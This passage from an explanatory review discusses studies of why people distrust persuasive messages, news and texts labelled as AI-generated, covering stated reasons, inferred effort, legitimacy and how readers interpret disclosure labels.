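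A decisive test would measure attitudes to AI in advance, label the same argument as the work of an AI or a human at random, and record opinions before and after. It would need a large sample. If Gallegos and colleagues had divided their participants into a more trusting and a less trusting half, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the label's effect only if it was about 5 points or more, over half of the message's average effect. To detect a difference of 3 points, they would have needed nearly 5,000 people. (Both figures are rough calculations from their published standard errors.)

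## The reasons people give for distrust

Ratings show how much people mark a message down, but not why. To find out, some researchers have asked participants to explain their ratings in their own words, and others have tested particular explanations by experiment. Many of the reasons people give concern the sender or AI as a technology rather than the message. This may help explain why general attitudes toward AI predict ratings so weakly.

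### Comments on vaccine messages and a tobacco video

After revealing ChatGPT's role in the vaccine messages, Gullison and Fu invited participants to comment on it. The most frequent word in the replies was "good". A minority were very negative and feared that ChatGPT would replace workers. Some found the messages "a bit over the top", and one participant was concerned about intellectual property. Gullison and Fu do not report how many people commented or how many raised each objection.

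Counting words is a crude way to analyse comments. "Good" could describe ChatGPT, the messages or vaccination, and the count would include "not good". Participants earned only 10 cents, so some might have typed "good" in the optional comment box just to finish quickly. The complaint about tone is more specific, but it may have more to do with the instructions than with AI, because the researchers told ChatGPT to make each tweet "more interesting".

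In *AI Awareness and Tobacco Policy Messaging Among US Adults*, Alber, Askay and colleagues (2025) collected ratings and comments. They showed 500 Americans a video in which a synthetic voice described becoming addicted to flavoured vapes, followed by a message in favour of ending flavoured tobacco sales. They then told one group that the narrator was AI, another that it was human, and a third that it was unknown whether the narrator was AI or human, while a fourth group was told nothing.

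Participants rated the speaker on 20 traits, such as competence and trustworthiness. The average was 3.25 out of 5 when they believed the narrator was AI and 3.65 when they believed it was human, and the differences among the four groups were significant (p = 0.001). Ratings of the message's effectiveness (3.51 and 3.75) and credibility (4.03 and 4.20) did not differ significantly. The label therefore affected opinions of the speaker more clearly than opinions of the message, as it did among the smokers in Chang and colleagues' experiment.

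Two research assistants drew up codes from a sample of the comments, tested them until they agreed at least 90% of the time, and then coded the rest. These are some of the results:

| Subject of comment | AI (116 people) | Human (138) | Unknown (121) | Nothing said (125) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The voice is monotone | 20 (17%) | 11 (8%) | 17 (14%) | 14 (11%) |
| The voice is AI | 14 (12%) | 4 (3%) | 7 (6%) | 3 (2%) |
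| The video is genuine | 10 (9%) | 14 (10%) | 22 (18%) | 18 (14%) |
| The video is convincing | 9 (8%) | 14 (10%) | 22 (18%) | 11 (9%) |
| Vaping is bad | 12 (10%) | 36 (26%) | 25 (21%) | 46 (37%) |

One participant wrote, "The voice is monotone and dead. Creepy." Such complaints were most common in the AI group, although everyone had heard the same voice. Participants learned about the narrator only after the video, so the label could have changed what they remembered or thought worth mentioning, but not how they listened.

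The largest difference is that people in the AI group were much less likely to criticise vaping than people who had been told nothing about the narrator. Alber and colleagues did not test these differences, but based on the counts, this one is nearly five standard errors, too large to dismiss as chance. The label may have drawn attention away from the argument and towards the narrator. The paper also says that people in the human group, in contrast to the AI group, called the video "genuine" and "convincing", but the counts for those two groups are almost the same.

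Only three of the 125 people in the last group mentioned that the voice was AI. This fits the evidence from blind ratings that people seldom think of AI unless someone raises it.

People with more positive attitudes to AI rated both the speaker and the message's effectiveness higher, by about 0.4 points for each additional point on the attitude scale. However, judging by the published test for the speaker ratings, that analysis included only 139 of the 500 participants. This is probably because the researchers adjusted for current use of flavoured tobacco, which they recorded only for the 148 people who had ever used it. They did not test whether the link was stronger in the AI group, so people who like AI may have rated the video higher whoever they thought was speaking.

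### Readers who changed their opinion of an author

The most detailed comments come from Japan. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had 261 people read texts written for six purposes, including persuasion, description and personal contact, and rate each author. The researchers then told them what percentage of the text AI had supposedly generated or edited, from 0 to 100, and highlighted those sentences. Participants rated the author again and were invited to explain any change.

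This produced 929 usable comments. Clustering software suggested 14 topics, which the researchers reduced to nine themes. The language model GPT-5 then assigned every comment to a theme, and two of the researchers independently checked the results.

| Theme | All texts (929 comments) | Persuasive texts (151) |
|---|---|---|
| Author less credible or expert | 144 | 18 |
| Awkward or mechanical style | 132 | 21 |
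| Lack of human effort | 103 | 16 |
| Wrong occasion for using AI | 82 | 25 |
| Loss of human touch and sincerity | 71 | 19 |
| AI used appropriately, as an assistant | 183 | 27 |
| Better quality or easier to read | 87 | 8 |
| Interest in AI or admiration for it | 69 | 10 |
| Reaction to learning that no AI was used | 58 | 7 |

The first five themes, all negative, account for 66% of the comments on persuasive texts and 56% of those on the other texts. The three persuasive texts were a political speech, a comment on a news article and an apology letter. But the apology may have attracted many of the objections, because sincerity is essential to an apology in a way that it is not to a policy argument. One reader of the apology wrote, "I can't help but question whether it's truly sincere."

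The objections also depended on how much of the work AI had supposedly done. Of the 103 comments about lack of effort, 77 were about texts with a stated AI share of at least half. Of the 183 comments that accepted AI as an assistant, 125 were about texts with a stated share below half. Many of these readers seem to have objected to authors handing over the work rather than to any use of AI.

### Objections to the message and objections to AI

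The reasons people give in these and other studies include errors, lack of effort or sincerity, lack of human experience, hidden motives, harm to jobs and copyright, and dislike of the style.

Several of Nakano and colleagues' participants doubted that authors had checked what AI told them. In two experiments with 4,034 Americans, Longoni, Fradkin, Cian and Pennycook (2022) found that participants rated AI's headlines as less accurate than human ones. The researchers had considered that people might instead believe AI-written news more, because they see AI as lacking human motives and emotions. Participants were more likely to reject AI's false headlines but also its true ones, which suggests general suspicion rather than better judgement.

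People who do not think AI has motives may still suspect the motives of whoever uses it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research by Li and Lu on AI-generated news images. People responded more favourably when the news organisation said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had done so to save money. Even so, they trusted the organisation less when it used generated images than when it used photographs.

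For *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people who had read news articles with AI labels. Two worried that an outlet could try to look transparent by misstating how much it used AI. When explaining why they would not subscribe to an outlet, 20 of the 34 mentioned a lack of trust, for example because of one-sided reporting, and 12 mentioned AI. One saw no need for an outlet "that makes most of the stuff with AI".

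An AI's lack of human experience matters most when a message depends on such experience. A reader in Japan felt that a text "lacked a soul", which is a matter of taste. But the tobacco video told a first-person story of addiction, which an AI cannot have experienced. Unless the script told a real person's story, a viewer who learned that the narrator was AI had reason to doubt the testimony.

These objections need not all affect how someone rates a message:

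| Reason | What it counts against | Must the reader know or suspect that AI was involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and invented facts | The message's accuracy | Yes, unless the reader spots an error |
| Lack of effort or sincerity | The sender, and messages that depend on sincerity | Yes |
| Lack of human experience | Personal testimony and emotional appeals | Yes |
| Hidden motives | The sender, and claims that readers cannot check | Yes |
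| Harm to jobs and copyright | AI and the companies that sell it | Yes, and the rating may still not change |
| Dislike of the style | The message | No |

Someone who worries about copyright can, without contradiction, call an AI-generated vaccine message clear and convincing, while someone enthusiastic about AI can find it over the top. Both cases would weaken the correlation between attitudes toward AI and ratings of the message.

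A person's general attitude toward AI may correlate only weakly with their ratings of its writing, because the attitude can include opinions that don't affect those ratings. Suppose the attitude is the sum of two unrelated parts that vary equally, one about AI's effect on society and the other about the quality of its writing. If only the second part affects ratings, and correlates with them at 0.20, the whole attitude will correlate with them at 0.20 divided by the square root of 2, or about 0.14. If opinions about writing are one of four such parts, the correlation falls to 0.10. It should be lower still when readers aren't told who or what wrote the text, because those who don't suspect AI can object only to the style or to errors they spot.

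### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

People can give a reason for their reaction that had nothing to do with it. The Japanese study contains unusually good evidence of this, because GPT-4o generated all the texts, with only minor human corrections, and the researchers highlighted sentences at random. One participant thought that AI had handled "the technical side while the human handled the emotional side". Another approved of how the sentences had become shorter "after the AI's editing", although no such editing had taken place. Some participants who believed a text contained no AI writing praised the author's intelligence and sincerity.

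The highlighted sentences may by chance have been more technical in some texts, but the division between human and AI writing was made up. The 132 complaints about style are therefore poor evidence that readers can recognise AI writing by its style. This problem affects complaints about effort less, because they depend on what readers believe about the author rather than on the sentences themselves.

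The way a question is asked can also suggest the reasons people give. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. The 76 who had concerns then read definitions of three kinds of legitimacy, meaning social appropriateness, and explained how her behaviour might violate each. ChatGPT scored every answer from 1 to 10 for how much it was about typicality (whether the behaviour is normal), commitment to the job, and authenticity.

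The scores closely matched the researchers' theory. In answers about "moral legitimacy", for instance, authenticity averaged 7.89, commitment 3.33 and typicality 2.13. But the definition of moral legitimacy included the word "sincere", and another definition included "common practice". Participants often repeated this wording, as in "It isn't something that is common practice." Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that they gave up some spontaneity to get comparable answers. The answers show that people can express these concerns when asked, but not how many would think of them unprompted. The 54 people without concerns did not get to explain their view.

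How researchers code the answers adds further uncertainty. A participant in Nakano and colleagues' study, commenting on a letter of encouragement, had wanted a few words in the writer's "own voice". The researchers coded this as an objection to using AI on the wrong occasion, but it could equally belong under loss of human touch. Coding can also leave out rare objections. Alber and colleagues built their themes from codes that applied to at least 5% of participants, so if a few people had worried about voice actors' jobs, the results would not show it.

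People's comments can still correct a mistaken reading of their behaviour, such as assuming that they check an article's source out of distrust. Prajod and colleagues let readers spend tokens to see the source of an article, and readers did so more often when a label disclosed AI use. In the interviews, 22 people said they had spent tokens out of interest in the topic, compared with 19 who mentioned trust.

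### Inferred effort

People often judge the quality of work partly by how much effort they think went into it, a habit psychologists call the effort heuristic. If readers assume that AI writes in seconds, an AI label could lower their opinion of a text.

Todasco and Cesare tested part of this explanation in their experiment with short stories. Readers typically guessed that a story took 148 minutes to write if it was credited to a human and 6 minutes if it was credited to Claude. Those who guessed longer times also tended to enjoy the story more. The correlation was 0.29 among all readers and 0.37 among those who saw Claude's name. Both figures use the logarithm of the guessed time, which reduces the influence of extreme guesses.

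But the label had little effect on enjoyment, which averaged 4.88 out of 7 for stories under Claude's name and 5.08 for stories under a human name. The difference was not significant. For one of the two stories, the researchers' model estimated that the AI label reduced enjoyment by about a point because readers guessed that less effort had gone into it. Yet readers enjoyed that story slightly more under Claude's name, 4.88 against 4.79.

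The label may have had some benefit that offset the loss. A simpler possibility is that enjoying a story leads readers to conclude that it took a long time to write. Todasco and Cesare did not vary perceived effort independently of the label, and they recommend that future experiments do so. Effort may also matter less for persuasive messages, since few people reading a health agency's leaflet care how long the agency spent on it.

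### Legitimacy

Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosing AI use lowers trust because it departs from what people expect of human work. In their account, people notice that the behaviour is unusual, then question the user's commitment and authenticity, and finally trust the user less.

To test this, they had 94 people imagine working in a warehouse and read a dismissal notice from the managing director to a colleague. Half saw that ChatGPT had drafted it, and the others saw only a loading symbol. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it (p = 0.03). Participants also rated how typical, committed and authentic the director was, and their answers fitted the proposed sequence. A replication gave similar results.

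The random assignment shows that disclosure lowered trust, but not that the other judgements caused the drop. Participants who were appalled by a dismissal letter from ChatGPT might have given the director low marks for everything. The researchers caution that they did not manipulate typicality, commitment or authenticity, so the links among them are only correlations.

Two findings from Schilke and Reimann's earlier experiments support an explanation based on social expectations over one based on dislike of AI. Glessmer, writing on a blog about teaching, quotes their conclusion that people condemn others for using AI "even when doing so themselves" and their finding that people trusted an AI agent that did a task alone more than a person who used AI for the same task. Someone who disliked AI should trust the person more. If the social explanation is right, the trust penalty should shrink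 as AI use becomes ordinary, whether or not people come to like the technology.

### The assumption that AI did everything

An "AI-generated" label does not specify what AI did. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested whether readers assume that AI did everything. About 3,000 people in the US and Britain rated the accuracy of ten news headlines and their own willingness to share them. A control group saw no labels. Four other groups saw labels on the AI-generated headlines, and three of the four also received a definition of "AI-generated".

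| Explanation of the label | Change in ratings compared with no label (6-point scales) |
|---|---|
| None | −0.10 (p = 0.009) |
| AI improved the clarity and style of a journalist's article | Not significant (p = 0.91) |
| AI wrote a first draft from a journalist's sources | Not significant (p = 0.32) |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 (p = 0.037) |

Readers who received no explanation reacted much like those who believed that AI had done everything. When the researchers asked what the label usually means, people agreed most strongly that AI had written the whole article. This experiment is better evidence than a comment, because the researchers changed what readers believed and observed the effect. But the definitions may have done more than correct an assumption, since mentioning a journalist could itself have reassured readers. The penalty for the AI label was also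 small. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, labelling headlines "false" lowered ratings more than three times as much as labelling them AI-generated.

A later test gives less reason to think that explanations help. Prajod and colleagues compared one-line labels with detailed ones, which listed the tasks AI had performed, stated that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Readers were willing to subscribe to the outlet after 50% of sessions without labels, 44% with one-line labels and 28% with detailed ones. Only 18 people saw the detailed labels, and everyone read the unlabelled articles first, so these percentages are imprecise and could partly reflect the order. The list of AI tasks may also have alarmed readers more than the human review reassured them. Even so, 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed labels.

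In Schilke and Reimann's earlier experiments, participants also trusted people less when they disclosed only limited AI use, such as proofreading. The results may differ because participants judged different things. A journalist's involvement is a good reason to think a headline is accurate, but doing part of the work does not excuse an author whom readers expected to do all of it.

Dislike of AI does not seem to determine how people interpret a label. PsyPost's *Readers struggle to understand AI's role in news writing, study suggests* describes a study of bylines containing phrases such as "with AI assistance". People with higher media literacy were more likely to think that AI had done most of the writing, but prior attitudes to AI made no significant difference. If sceptics and enthusiasts are equally likely to assume that AI wrote the whole text, that assumption could lower average ratings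 without creating much of a link between ratings and attitudes.
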